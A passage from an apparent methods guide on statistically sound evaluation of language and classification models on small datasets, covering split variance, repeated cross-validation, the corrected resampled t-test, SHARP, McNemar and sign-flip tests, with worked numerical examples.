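In 2019 Jason Anastasopoulos and Andrew Whitford published a guide to machine learning for public administration researchers. Their example classifier decides whether a tweet from a US federal agency expresses "moral reputation", for instance by presenting the agency as compassionate or honest. They split 200 labelled tweets into 140 for training and 60 for testing. The classifier's precision, the share of tweets it labelled positive that really were positive, was 86.7%. They then used it to label 26,402 more tweets and compare agencies.

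De Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, reproduced this result exactly and then reran the study with 1,000 different random splits. Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.14. They report that only six runs matched or beat the published figure. That seems inconsistent with the mean and standard deviation, which would normally imply around 80 such runs, but the published split was lucky by either count. Preparing the text differently did not help, as the median precision stayed between 0.59 and 0.71.

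De Vos and Verberne conclude that the model is unstable, but the spread alone does not prove this, because a perfectly stable model would have given much the same spread on such a small test set. The model found only about 30% of the positive tweets, so in a test set of 60 it labelled about 11 tweets positive. A precision of 0.69 measured on 11 tweets has a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 11) ≈ 0.14, the same as the observed standard deviation.

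A better reason to distrust this model is that removing common and rare words deleted 95% of the words in the labelled tweets. It also left a quarter of the unlabelled tweets with no words, and the model labelled all of those as being about moral reputation.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call the same problem "lucky folds". On political texts, RoBERTa could have an F-score of 0.81 on one fold and 0.9 on another. They recommend repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times with new folds and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the 100 scores. Another researcher who does the same with the same data should get nearly the same numbers. That makes the result easy to check, but it doesn't make it accurate, because both averages share whatever error the texts cause.

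Varying the training set between runs matters most when the set is very small. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested whether pretraining a model on the test texts, without their labels, gives it an unfair advantage. The experiment used 25 classification tasks with 50 or 100 labelled training examples each. Dubey drew new training and test sets 20 to 100 times for each task, fine-tuned 81,000 models in total, and found no consistent advantage.

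Dubey then repeated the analysis as if each task had only one training set and one test set, as is usual for benchmarks, choosing the sets at random 500 times. In one setting, with 100 training and 500 test examples, there was a 47% chance of finding a significant effect in one direction or the other. Averaging over 25 tasks was not enough to make up for using only one random pair of sets per task.

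### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no training split, so researchers can test it on the whole dataset except the demonstrations. With no test split to resample, repeated runs have to vary something else.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a prompted model's score on a question into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from testing on only a sample of questions, which vary in difficulty. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise, just as running more seeds on a fixed split reduces only the variance due to the seed.

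Averaging is still worthwhile when two models answer the same questions, because much of the data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, then cancels out. Wang found that in such comparisons the prediction noise is usually larger than the data noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models was about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points after averaging many answers. When measuring a single model's accuracy, none of the data noise cancels out, so averaging reduces only the noise from variation in the answers.

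Repeated runs sometimes give nearly the same score. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising and got F-scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Picking a label from a short list leaves less room for variation than writing a program or a long chain of reasoning. Two or three runs are enough to find out whether the scores vary much. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer makes a score easier to reproduce, but not a better estimate of the model's ability.

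The demonstrations in a prompt are in effect a very small training set, and, as Dubey notes, results are sensitive to which ones researchers choose. A study that uses the same five demonstrations throughout has tested only one possible set. It is better to draw new ones for each run, from passages that the run does not test.

### The 3×2 blocked design

The training sets of random 80/20 splits largely overlap. With 1,000 sentences, two training sets of 800 share 640 on average, which is one reason the resulting scores are related. Dietterich recommended repeated two-fold cross-validation because training on half the data reduces this overlap.

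Xue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison*, use a version that controls the overlap exactly. It works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset at random into four equal blocks, A, B, C and D.
2. Combine them into two halves in each of the three possible ways: AB and CD, AC and BD, AD and BC.
3. For each pair of halves, train on one and test on the other, then swap them. This gives six models.

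Any two training halves from different pairs share exactly one block, and every example appears in a test set three times. Although the design is called blocked, the blocks are random quarters of the data, not contiguous stretches of the file. In the invented dataset, the researchers would randomly assign whole passages to the four blocks, 62 or 63 to each.

Xue and colleagues tested the design on three language tasks with a known but tiny difference between two models (0.05 to 0.38 points). They repeated each procedure 1,000 times and counted how often it ranked the better model first. They mainly compared the design with six random splits that had a training-to-test ratio of 8 to 1.

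| Task | One random split | Six random splits | 3×2, plain average | 3×2, majority vote | 3×2, larger of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling who did what in a sentence | 63.6% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| Finding names | 67.8% | 89.3% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 59.0% | 66.5% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

They recommend the last column, whose procedure estimates model A's lead over model B in two ways and keeps the larger estimate. This could only help in the experiment, because A was always the better model. In a real comparison nobody knows which model is better, and if A is the new method, the rule is biased towards it. The majority vote is also flawed, because it scores the combined predictions of three models instead of the single model that people would use.

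That leaves the plain average, which beat six random splits on only one of the three tasks. On that task, the difference between the models was larger when they trained on half the data. The design therefore tests which method is better with 500 training sentences rather than 800. It is a reasonable choice when researchers can run both methods and half the data is enough to train them, but its scores are not comparable with a published baseline from an 80/20 split.

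### Tuning inside every training part

Because automatic tuning counts as part of the method, each run has to repeat the search for good settings, using only the training part of its split. The steps for one split of the invented dataset are:

1. Set aside the 50 test passages.
2. Divide the other 200 passages into three inner folds, keeping passages whole.
3. Score every candidate setting by cross-validation on the inner folds.
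4. Retrain with the best setting on all 200 passages.
5. Score the result once on the test passages.

With 12 candidate settings this takes 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 training runs per split, or 740 for 20 splits. In five-fold cross-validation, tuning once on the first split and reusing the settings for the others could make the scores on folds two to five too high. The test sets of those folds all lie inside the training part of fold one, so the search would already have used their labels.

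Replacing the inner folds with a single validation set takes less computation and still follows the rule. In their experiments with neural networks, Eve and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 20% to decide which version of the model to keep and 20% for the test. Searching fewer settings also reduces computation and follows the rule, as long as the baseline gets the same number of tries.

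Tuning separately on each split can make resampling more useful. On simulated data, the small neural network's sample gain after 20 splits rose from 6.8 with fixed settings to 14.2 when each split had its own search. The searches chose different settings on different splits, so the models made different errors. For a method based on decision trees, the search chose nearly the same settings each time, and the gain hardly changed (4.3 and 3.8).

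### Choosing the number of runs

Whether more splits are worth their cost depends on how similar the models' errors are, and researchers can measure this early. The redundancy, a statistic that Eve and colleagues propose, takes three steps:

1. After three random splits, take each pair of splits and find the examples that both tested.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two models' errors on those examples, and average it over the pairs.
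3. Multiply by the test share.

The sample gain after K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω), where ω is the redundancy. If the average correlation in the invented dataset is 0.9, then ω = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The gain is 4.5 after 20 splits and 5.3 after 100, so the last 80 splits would add little. With a correlation of 0.5, ω is 0.1 and the gains are 6.9 and 9.2.

High redundancy predicts a small gain more reliably than low redundancy predicts a large one. In a test on 12,150 simulated runs, none of the third with the highest redundancy reached a sample gain of 8 after 20 splits, and only about 34% of the third with the lowest redundancy reached 7. On Yelp, the formula predicted the gains to within about 30%. Redundancy estimates are steadier with five splits than with three. The statistic works only for scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, so it does not work for F-scores.

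Two complete rounds of five-fold cross-validation give a similar check, since each sentence then has results from two different models. If ρ is the correlation between those results, the standard error after r rounds is roughly 1.3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/r) points for the invented dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error falls from 1.3 after one round to 1.1 after two and 1.0 after four. At ρ = 0.9, it stays at about 1.2 from the second round on.

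For a dataset of this size, a sensible procedure is:

1. Time one complete run, including tuning, and work out how many runs the budget allows for each method.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation with whole passages in each fold and a new seed for every run. If only five runs are affordable, this is a much better use of them than five seeds on one split.
3. Check for failed runs. If one score is far below the others, plan for at least 20 runs, because the mean now depends on how often failures happen.
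4. Run a second round with new folds and calculate the correlation between the errors. Stop if it is about 0.9 or higher, and otherwise continue to four rounds.
5. Base these decisions only on cost, failures and redundancy. Anyone who stops when the new method happens to be ahead will overstate its gain.
6. Save the splits, the seeds and every prediction, because the significance tests need them.

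Twenty runs often take less time than people expect, because models train quickly on small datasets. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, 1,000 times on about 1,000 reviews in nine hours, or half a minute per run. The researchers in the invented example could do 20 such runs in about ten minutes. Their standard error would still be at least about one point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point gain they want to establish.

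## Testing the difference when both models can be run

Even after 20 runs, one method's average score on the invented dataset has a standard error of about one point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point gain. The difference between two methods often varies much less, because a fold full of hard sentences lowers both scores. Researchers who can run the baseline themselves should therefore test the differences, using a test that fits the way they produced them.

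### Taking the difference split by split

In a paired comparison, researchers run both methods on the same splits and subtract the baseline's score from the new method's score on each split. They still tune each method separately, using only the training part of each split.

The baseline in an earlier example scored 84%, 83%, 82%, 85% and 66% on five blocks of the invented file, with legal texts in the last block. Suppose the new method scores 85%, 84%, 84%, 85% and 68% on the same blocks. The means are 80.0% and 81.2%. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the gain, because the legal block spreads out both sets. The differences on each block are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2 points, and the standard error calculated from them is only 0.4 points.

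Pairing removes the variation that both methods share. It does not make the five differences independent of each other, so 0.4 is too small.

### Why the ordinary t-test fails on fold scores

Suppose the researchers now run both methods with ten-fold cross-validation. Each fold holds 25 whole passages, or 100 sentences, so a one-point difference is one sentence. The new method's lead on the ten folds is 2, 1, 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 2, −1 and 1 points.

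The ordinary paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{S^2/K}}.$$

Here K is the number of differences, $\bar{d}$ is their mean and $S^2$ is their sample variance. The mean is 1.0 and the variance is 12/9 ≈ 1.33, so the standard error is 0.37 and t = 2.74. With nine degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.02, which many papers would report as a significant improvement.

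The formula is valid for ten independent measurements. But any two of the ten training sets share 800 of their 900 sentences, and every test fold is training data for the other nine models. Dietterich pointed out this dependence in 1998. If the new method happens to suit these 1,000 sentences, it will lead on most folds, and their agreement will look like independent evidence.

The formula for the variance of a mean over resampled splits applies to differences too. With σ² for the true variance of one difference and ρ for the correlation between two of them, it becomes

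$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{K} + \rho\right).$$

The ordinary test leaves out the second term, which is the floor. It also underestimates σ², because $S^2$ equals only σ²(1 − ρ) on average. Together, the two errors make t too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.45. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds makes the factor much larger. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would give a significant result for two equally good methods, if the differences follow a normal distribution and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.1.

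| Rounds of ten-fold cross-validation | Differences in the test | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15% |
| 3 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 57% |
| 30 | 300 | 74% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 85% |

The rate climbs towards 100% because two methods that are equally good on average still differ slightly on any particular 1,000 sentences. Each extra round measures that chance difference again, and the test treats the result as new data.

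A single round of cross-validation does not provide enough information to estimate ρ from the fold scores and correct for it. It gives a mean and a sample variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, σ² and ρ. In the example, $S^2$ = 1.33 fits a variance of 1.33 with no correlation, which gives t = 2.74, and fits equally well a variance of 2.67 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives t = 0.83. In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Any test on ordinary fold scores therefore has to assume something about the correlation.

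### False positives in simulations

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the false positive rate directly. They drew up to 100 separate samples of 100 to 2,000 examples from each of four large datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest maps and metabolic networks. For each sample they did the following:

1. Make two copies and scramble the labels of the same share of examples in each, choosing the examples independently.
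2. Train the same algorithm on both copies with identical folds, and score it on the original labels.
3. Apply the test to the differences between the two sets of scores.

Both models learn from equally bad labels, so neither is better on average and every significant result is a false positive. Across 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, share of scrambled labels and tuning method, the paired t-test had an average false positive rate of about 19% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation. After 30 rounds the average was 77%, and the rate was too high in every combination. These averages are close to the 15% and 74% expected with a correlation of 0.1.

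Two common variations did not help. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, also assumes independence and did about as badly. Entering every test example separately, instead of one average per fold, made the problem worse, raising the rate after one round from 24% to 38% on the metabolic data.

Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile, as long as the test does not count the repeats as independent.

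### How common the error is

Zeng and colleagues also searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. They found 1,875 such comparisons. More than half (1,008) did not clearly report a test or a confidence interval. For most of the others, the procedure was unclear or did not use fold scores. Of the remaining 210 studies, whose tests they could judge, 204 (97%) used one that ignores the dependence between folds.

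The share did not fall over the five years, and it was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or among studies that shared their code and data. Zeng and colleagues list three of their own earlier papers among those that made the mistake, and conclude that researchers don't know about the problem. They do not claim that 97% of the findings are wrong, since a large difference can survive a stricter test, though a gain of a point or two with p = 0.03 may not.

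The figures come from biomedicine, and there is no equivalent count for research on text. Papers that propose new machine-learning methods more often report no test at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### The corrected resampled t-test

The usual correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003). They objected that most tests in the machine-learning literature ignored the variation due to the choice of training set. Their test assumes that the correlation between scores equals the share of the data used for testing, because the correlation cannot be estimated from the scores themselves. The floor for resampled splits relied on the same approximation.

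The derivation takes two steps. Since $S^2$ is on average σ²(1 − ρ), replace σ² in the variance of the mean by $S^2/(1-\rho)$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) \approx S^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right).$$

Then set ρ to the test share, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2}},$$

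with K − 1 degrees of freedom as before. The only change from the ordinary test is that 1/K has become 1/K plus the ratio of test size to training size.

For the ten invented folds, 1/10 becomes 1/10 + 100/900 ≈ 0.211. The standard error rises from 0.37 to 0.53 points, t falls from 2.74 to 1.88, and p rises from about 0.02 to about 0.09, so the gain is no longer significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gain widens from (0.2, 1.8) to (−0.2, 2.2) points.

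With 30 rounds of ten folds, K is 300 and the factor is 1/300 + 1/9 ≈ 0.114. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, the corrected t would be 2.56 (p ≈ 0.01), while the ordinary test would give t = 15. Further rounds could raise the corrected t to 2.60 at most. The drop in the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 partly reflects a real gain in precision, because the result of a single round depends on how the passages were assigned to folds. Since adding rounds can lower the p-value this much, researchers also have a reason to fix the number of rounds before looking at any p-values.

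The assumed correlation is a rough guess that suits random splits, where two test sets overlap on average by the share of the data held out for testing. The test folds in one round of cross-validation do not overlap, so the correlation comes from the training sets. The 19% false positive rate in the simulations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, so the assumed 0.1 for ten folds is about right on average and too low in some cases.

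In simulations with scrambled labels, the corrected test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of the combinations with five folds and in 44% with ten. In an alternative scheme, the rate stayed within 5%. The results probably differ because each scrambled copy keeps the same wrong labels in every fold, which makes the fold differences more alike than they would be for two methods that learn from the same labels. If so, the alternative scheme is closer to an ordinary benchmark comparison. Five folds are still the safer choice, because the correction then uses a correlation of 0.2 between fold differences.

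The corrected test requires all 300 fold differences. A common mistake is to average the ten folds of each round and enter only the 30 round averages. Every round covers the same 1,000 sentences, so these averages vary far less than single folds, and the false positive rate is high again. The formula is short enough for a spreadsheet, and the machine-learning package Weka implements it as *PairedCorrectedTTester*.

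### What the correction costs

A test that rarely raises false alarms can also miss real differences. Eve and colleagues applied the corrected test to image classifiers whose true ranking they knew from a very large test set. There was a real difference in 14 comparisons, which used 30 to 800 images in total. In nine of them, the test did not detect the difference in any of 50 repetitions, even after 20 splits. It did best with 800 images and a true difference of about four points, which it detected in 26% to 32% of repetitions.

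In those repetitions, the better network had the better average over 20 splits every time. An average can therefore rank two models correctly even when there is too little data for a test to confirm the ranking. A non-significant result on a few hundred examples is weak evidence that two methods are equally good, and researchers should report the estimated gain and its interval alongside the p-value.

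### Tests that train on half of the data

Some tests avoid guessing the correlation by changing the splits. The 5×2 test, which Dietterich proposed in 1998, uses five rounds of two-fold cross-validation. In each round, the researchers split the dataset into random halves, train both methods on one half and test them on the other, then swap. Round r gives two differences, $A_r$ and $B_r$, from training sets with no examples in common. Their variance is $S_r^2 = (A_r - B_r)^2/2$, and the statistic is

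$$t = \frac{A_1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}S_r^2}},$$

with five degrees of freedom. The numerator is a single difference, the first one.

Suppose the invented dataset gives the pairs (1.2, 0.4), (0.8, 1.6), (2.0, 0.6), (0.4, 1.2) and (1.0, 0.8). The denominator is 0.63, so t = 1.2/0.63 = 1.92 and p ≈ 0.11. If the two halves of the first round had come in the opposite order, t would be 0.64 and p ≈ 0.55. An arbitrary label should not matter that much. In 1999 Ethem Alpaydin proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

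$$F = \frac{\sum_{r}(A_r^2+B_r^2)}{2\sum_{r}S_r^2}.$$

Here F = 12.4/3.92 ≈ 3.2, which gives p ≈ 0.11 with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, regardless of the order. In the simulations, both tests kept the false positive rate at or below 5%, but the F-test detected more real differences, so there is little reason to use the original t-test.

Zeng and colleagues propose a third design, the split-half repeated test, or SHARP. One round works as follows:

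1. Divide the dataset at random into halves A and B.
2. Run a complete cross-validation of both methods inside A, and another inside B.
3. Average the differences within each half, which gives one number per half.

After J rounds there are 2J numbers. The two from one round share no examples, so they are independent, and the typical gap between them reveals the variance σ². Numbers from different rounds share examples, and how closely they resemble each other reveals the correlation ρ. The variance of the overall mean is then

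$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),$$

and software estimates both quantities from the data. This solves the problem of three unknowns, because the split into halves supplies the missing piece of information.

In the simulations, SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all combinations. To measure power, Zeng and colleagues scrambled the labels of only one copy, so that the model trained on the clean copy was really better. SHARP with five folds detected the difference more often than any other valid test, and on average 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 t-test. The corrected t-test detected it nearly as often as SHARP in this scheme and equally often in the alternative one. Zeng and colleagues, who invented SHARP, designed these simulations themselves, and other groups have yet to repeat them on text.

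SHARP needs many training runs. Sixty rounds with five folds in each half take 600 runs per method, twice as many as 60 rounds of ordinary five-fold cross-validation. At half a minute a run, that is five hours for each method. Each model also trains on less than half of the data, in the invented case 400 sentences instead of 800. The method that is better with 400 may be worse with 800. Eve and colleagues found this with image classifiers, where one network was better with 24 or 80 training images and worse with 240 or 400. The 5×2 tests have the same weakness.

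For the invented dataset, the corrected t-test on repeated five-fold cross-validation is the better default because it tests the methods at the training size the paper will report. SHARP is a good check if the researchers have the computing time and expect the methods to rank the same on half of the data.

### Two fixed models on the same test set

These tests compare methods and need repeated training. One test set is enough to compare two particular models, such as two prompted language models. If its examples are unrelated, each is an independent observation, so a significance test on individual examples is valid.

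When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard choice is McNemar's test from 1947. Suppose two fixed models label the same 200 invented sentences:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 150 | 8 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 12 | 30 |

The baseline gets 158 right (79%) and the new model 162 (81%). The 180 sentences on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference, so the test uses only the 20 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would be p ≈ 0.50. McNemar's original formula, (12 − 8)²/(12 + 8) = 0.8, gives p ≈ 0.37, but it relies on an approximation that is poor for so few disagreements. The exact version is preferable and easy to compute. With 20 disagreements, a split of 15 to 5, a gain of five points, would be just significant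 (p ≈ 0.04).

Pairing also affects the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.2 points when calculated from the models' disagreements and 4.0 points if researchers treat the two accuracies as independent.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used the exact test to check whether more efficient ways of running a language model make it worse. They put 25,282 questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version that stores some intermediate results in lower precision. The original alone was right on 1,241 questions, and the lower-precision version alone on 1,042. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, which is 4.2 standard errors in the paired calculation (p ≈ 0.00002) but only 1.8 if the accuracies are treated as independent. As a check, they ran the original model again. The second run gained 168 correct answers and lost 163, and the test correctly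 showed no significant difference.

Their test is one-sided because they only wanted to detect damage, and this halves the p-value. A new method could also perform worse than the baseline, so a two-sided test is fairer for that comparison.

Scores are not always right or wrong. A summary may get 0.6 out of 1, for instance. The paired bootstrap handles such scores and gives a confidence interval:

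1. Draw 200 examples at random from the 200 test examples, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the two models on the drawn examples, always keeping both models' scores for an example together.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For the table above, the interval runs from about −2.4 to 6.4 points. Wang compared two training variants of one model on 500 programming tasks. An unpaired bootstrap, which resamples each model's tasks separately, showed no meaningful difference. With a paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when each task's score was averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints.

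Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 examples because they were often inaccurate in simulations. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses other methods at that size and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples. Arawjo also warns that a language model used as a judge may slightly favour one model's style, and the test will then find a significant difference that reflects this bias. Correcting the bias requires human scores for some of the examples, and the correction is still needed when the judge and humans agree closely.

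These tests hold the training set fixed, so a significant McNemar result on one split shows that one trained model beats another on sentences like those in the test set, but not that the new method would also do better with another training set. Applying the test to the pooled predictions from all ten folds does not solve this, because it brings back the dependence that raised the false positive rate from 24% to 38% on the metabolic data.

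### Reruns do not add questions

Researchers often run a small benchmark several times to average out the variation in a language model's answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, ran the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ten times for its index. This gives 300 answers to the same 30 problems.

Kübler and colleagues show what goes wrong when a test treats them as 300 observations. If both models give exactly the same answers in every run, the reruns contain no new information. But if researchers add up the counts, the 12-to-8 split from the table becomes 60 to 40 after five runs, with p ≈ 0.06, and 120 to 80 after ten, with p ≈ 0.006. After 50 runs it is 600 to 400, and p is below one in a billion. More runs can make the p-value arbitrarily small, although the new model still leads by four sentences out of 200. Real reruns vary somewhat, which weakens the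 effect but does not remove it. Adding up the counts is the same error as entering 30 rounds of cross-validation into an ordinary t-test.

The remedy is to average first. Each model gets one score per question, such as 0.7 if it was right in seven runs out of ten, and the researchers then use a sign-flip permutation test:

1. Subtract the baseline's average score from the new model's on every question, and take the mean of these differences.
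2. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign, and calculate the mean again. If the models are equally good, the sign of each difference is a matter of chance.
3. Repeat this m times, count the b random means that are at least as far from zero as the real one, and report p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of this test on an open OpenAI model that answered every question 24 times. An identical rerun showed no significant change (p ≈ 0.76). A version limited to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000 scored 7.0 points lower (p = 0.00001, the smallest value possible with 100,000 permutations).

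Averaging also makes the comparison more sensitive, as long as questions remain the unit of analysis. On HumanEval, Wang found that averaging lowered the standard error, which reduces the smallest significant difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

The sign-flip test is valid for per-question differences because the questions are separate draws from a larger population. Zeng and colleagues found that the same test produces too many false positives on per-fold differences, because the folds are not separate draws.

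### The unit of analysis when examples come in groups

If the test examples come in related groups, the independent unit is the group. Suppose the new model had won 16 of the 20 disagreements on the invented test set, giving p ≈ 0.012. If the four sentences of a passage always have the same outcome, because a model that misunderstands a passage gets all of it wrong, those 20 disagreements represent only five passages. Four of the five favour the new model, so p is 0.375. Even five wins out of five would give p ≈ 0.06.

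Real passages lie somewhere between these extremes, and the researchers don't have to know where. They add up the differences within each passage and flip the sign of each total, rather than the signs of single sentence differences. A bootstrap also draws whole passages. The p-value is still right if the sentences in a passage are related, and the test loses little power if they aren't.

The test should use the same groups that the researchers used to split the data. If an evaluation has several questions on each document, they should count documents, and if it has several rewordings of each question, they should count original questions. When there are both reruns and groups, the researchers average each example's results over the reruns first and then combine the examples within each group.

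Tests on fold scores need less adjustment. If each passage lies within one fold, related sentences affect only the size of the difference between the models' scores on that fold, and the spread between folds already reflects this. For the corrected t-test, the ratio of test size to training size is again 1/9 (25 passages to 225). In SHARP and the 5×2 tests, the two halves must share no passages to be independent.

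### Which test fits which situation

All of these tests require the baseline's answers, or at least its score on every split. If the only baseline result available is a single score from an older paper, the results can't be paired, and the comparison needs a different test, which has its own weaknesses.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is valid for comparing two models across several datasets, using one average difference per dataset, because scores from separate datasets are independent. Scores from cross-validation folds are not, so the test is invalid for them. Zeng and colleagues recommend it for six or more datasets and note that it has little power with fewer than ten. For two to five datasets, they advise running a valid test on each one and checking whether the results agree.

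| Situation | What a significant result supports | Test | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods trained many times on one small dataset | The method is better on new data of this kind | Corrected resampled t-test on repeated five-fold cross-validation | One fold's difference |
| The same, with cheap training and enough data in each half | The method is better when trained on less than half of the data | SHARP | One half's average difference |
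| Only ten runs per method, and a false alarm would be costly | The method is better when trained on half of the data | 5×2 F-test | One half's difference |
| Two fixed models, answers right or wrong | This model is better than that one | Exact McNemar test | One test example |
| Two fixed models, graded scores or repeated answers | This model is better than that one | Sign-flip test, or paired bootstrap with at least 100 examples | One test example, averaged over reruns |
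| Several seeds on one frozen split | The method is better with this particular training set | Sign-flip test | One test example, averaged over seeds |
| Fixed models and related test examples | This model is better on new groups | Sign-flip test or paired bootstrap on whole groups | One passage, document or author |
| Six or more datasets | The method is better across datasets of this kind | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | One dataset's average difference |

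## Testing against a published number with a one-sample t-test

When the baseline's code and predictions are missing, researchers have only its published score, such as the 80.0% for the invented dataset. The one-sample t-test then looks like the obvious choice, since it tests whether the mean of several scores differs from one fixed number:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}-b}{s/\sqrt{K}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the new method's K scores, b is the baseline, and the test has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The only number used from the older paper is b.

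The null hypothesis is that the new method's average score over infinitely many runs would equal the published score b. The p-value is valid only if the new method's K scores are independent and b is a fixed, exactly known number. On a small benchmark, both assumptions usually fail, because the K scores share test sentences and b is itself a measurement with some error.

### The running example, worked three ways

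Suppose the researchers train the new method with five seeds on one frozen split and get 81.0%, 80.5%, 82.0%, 81.0% and 81.5%. The mean is 81.2% and the standard deviation is 0.57 points, so the standard error is 0.57/√5 ≈ 0.255 points. The mean is 1.2 points above the published 80.0%, so t = 1.2/0.255 ≈ 4.7 and p ≈ 0.009.

That p-value shows that the average over all possible seeds almost certainly differs from 80.0% on these 200 test sentences. But the paper will claim that the method does better on new sentences, and the choice of 200 test sentences carries a standard error of about 2.8 points, eleven times the standard error from the choice of seeds. Running more seeds doesn't reduce the error from the choice of sentences.

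Some of the 2.8 points would cancel if the earlier paper had tested its baseline on the same 200 sentences, as in the McNemar example. The amount depends on which sentences each method gets wrong, and you can't tell that from a published score.

The published score still limits how significant the gain can be. Suppose one run of the new method gets 162 of the 200 sentences right and the baseline got 160. The p-value is lowest if the new method got all of those 160 right and two more. An exact McNemar test on those two disagreements gives p = 0.5, so the gain can't be significant on this test set, whichever sentences the baseline got right.

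*The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured the effect of leaving out one source of variation in a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in the language model BERT. The comparison used 25 pretraining seeds for each method and a bias score based on 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132.

Tests over seeds are common, and some papers interpret them correctly. *BanglishDepYT* (2026), on detecting depression in Bengali social media comments, trained two models with ten seeds each and tested them on the same 150 comments. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0013. The paper states that this test accounts only for the randomness of training, and it adds a McNemar test on the individual predictions.

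Now suppose the researchers draw a new split for each of the five runs and get 84.0%, 78.0%, 81.5%, 83.0% and 79.5%. The mean is again 81.2, but the standard deviation is 2.46 because the scores now also reflect which sentences were in the test set. The standard error is 1.10, so t = 1.1 and p = 0.34. This standard error is still too small because the splits share sentences. The Nadeau and Bengio correction, which also works for a one-sample test, raises the standard error to 1.65 and p to 0.51.

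Running more splits can turn p = 0.34 into a significant result without adding new data, because every split draws on the same 1,000 sentences. With the same mean and spread, the uncorrected test would reach significance at 19 splits, and at fifty it gives t = 3.4 and p ≈ 0.001. The corrected test allows for this overlap and gives t = 0.94 and p = 0.35 at fifty splits. Even with unlimited splits, its t would not rise above 0.97.

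The last column of the table shows how often each test would give a significant difference at the 5% level if the new method's true accuracy were exactly 80.0%. These rates assume normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.2 between splits, the same correlation used in the correction.

| Runs | Test | Standard error (points) | t | p | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds, frozen split | Ordinary | 0.25 | 4.7 | 0.009 | about 80% |
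| 5 resampled splits | Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 14% |
| 5 resampled splits | Corrected | 1.65 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 50 resampled splits | Ordinary | 0.35 | 3.4 | 0.001 | 59% |
| 50 resampled splits | Corrected | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 5% |

The frozen split does worst because almost any test set is a little easier or harder than average, and five seeds measure that small deviation very precisely.

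### The published score is a measurement too

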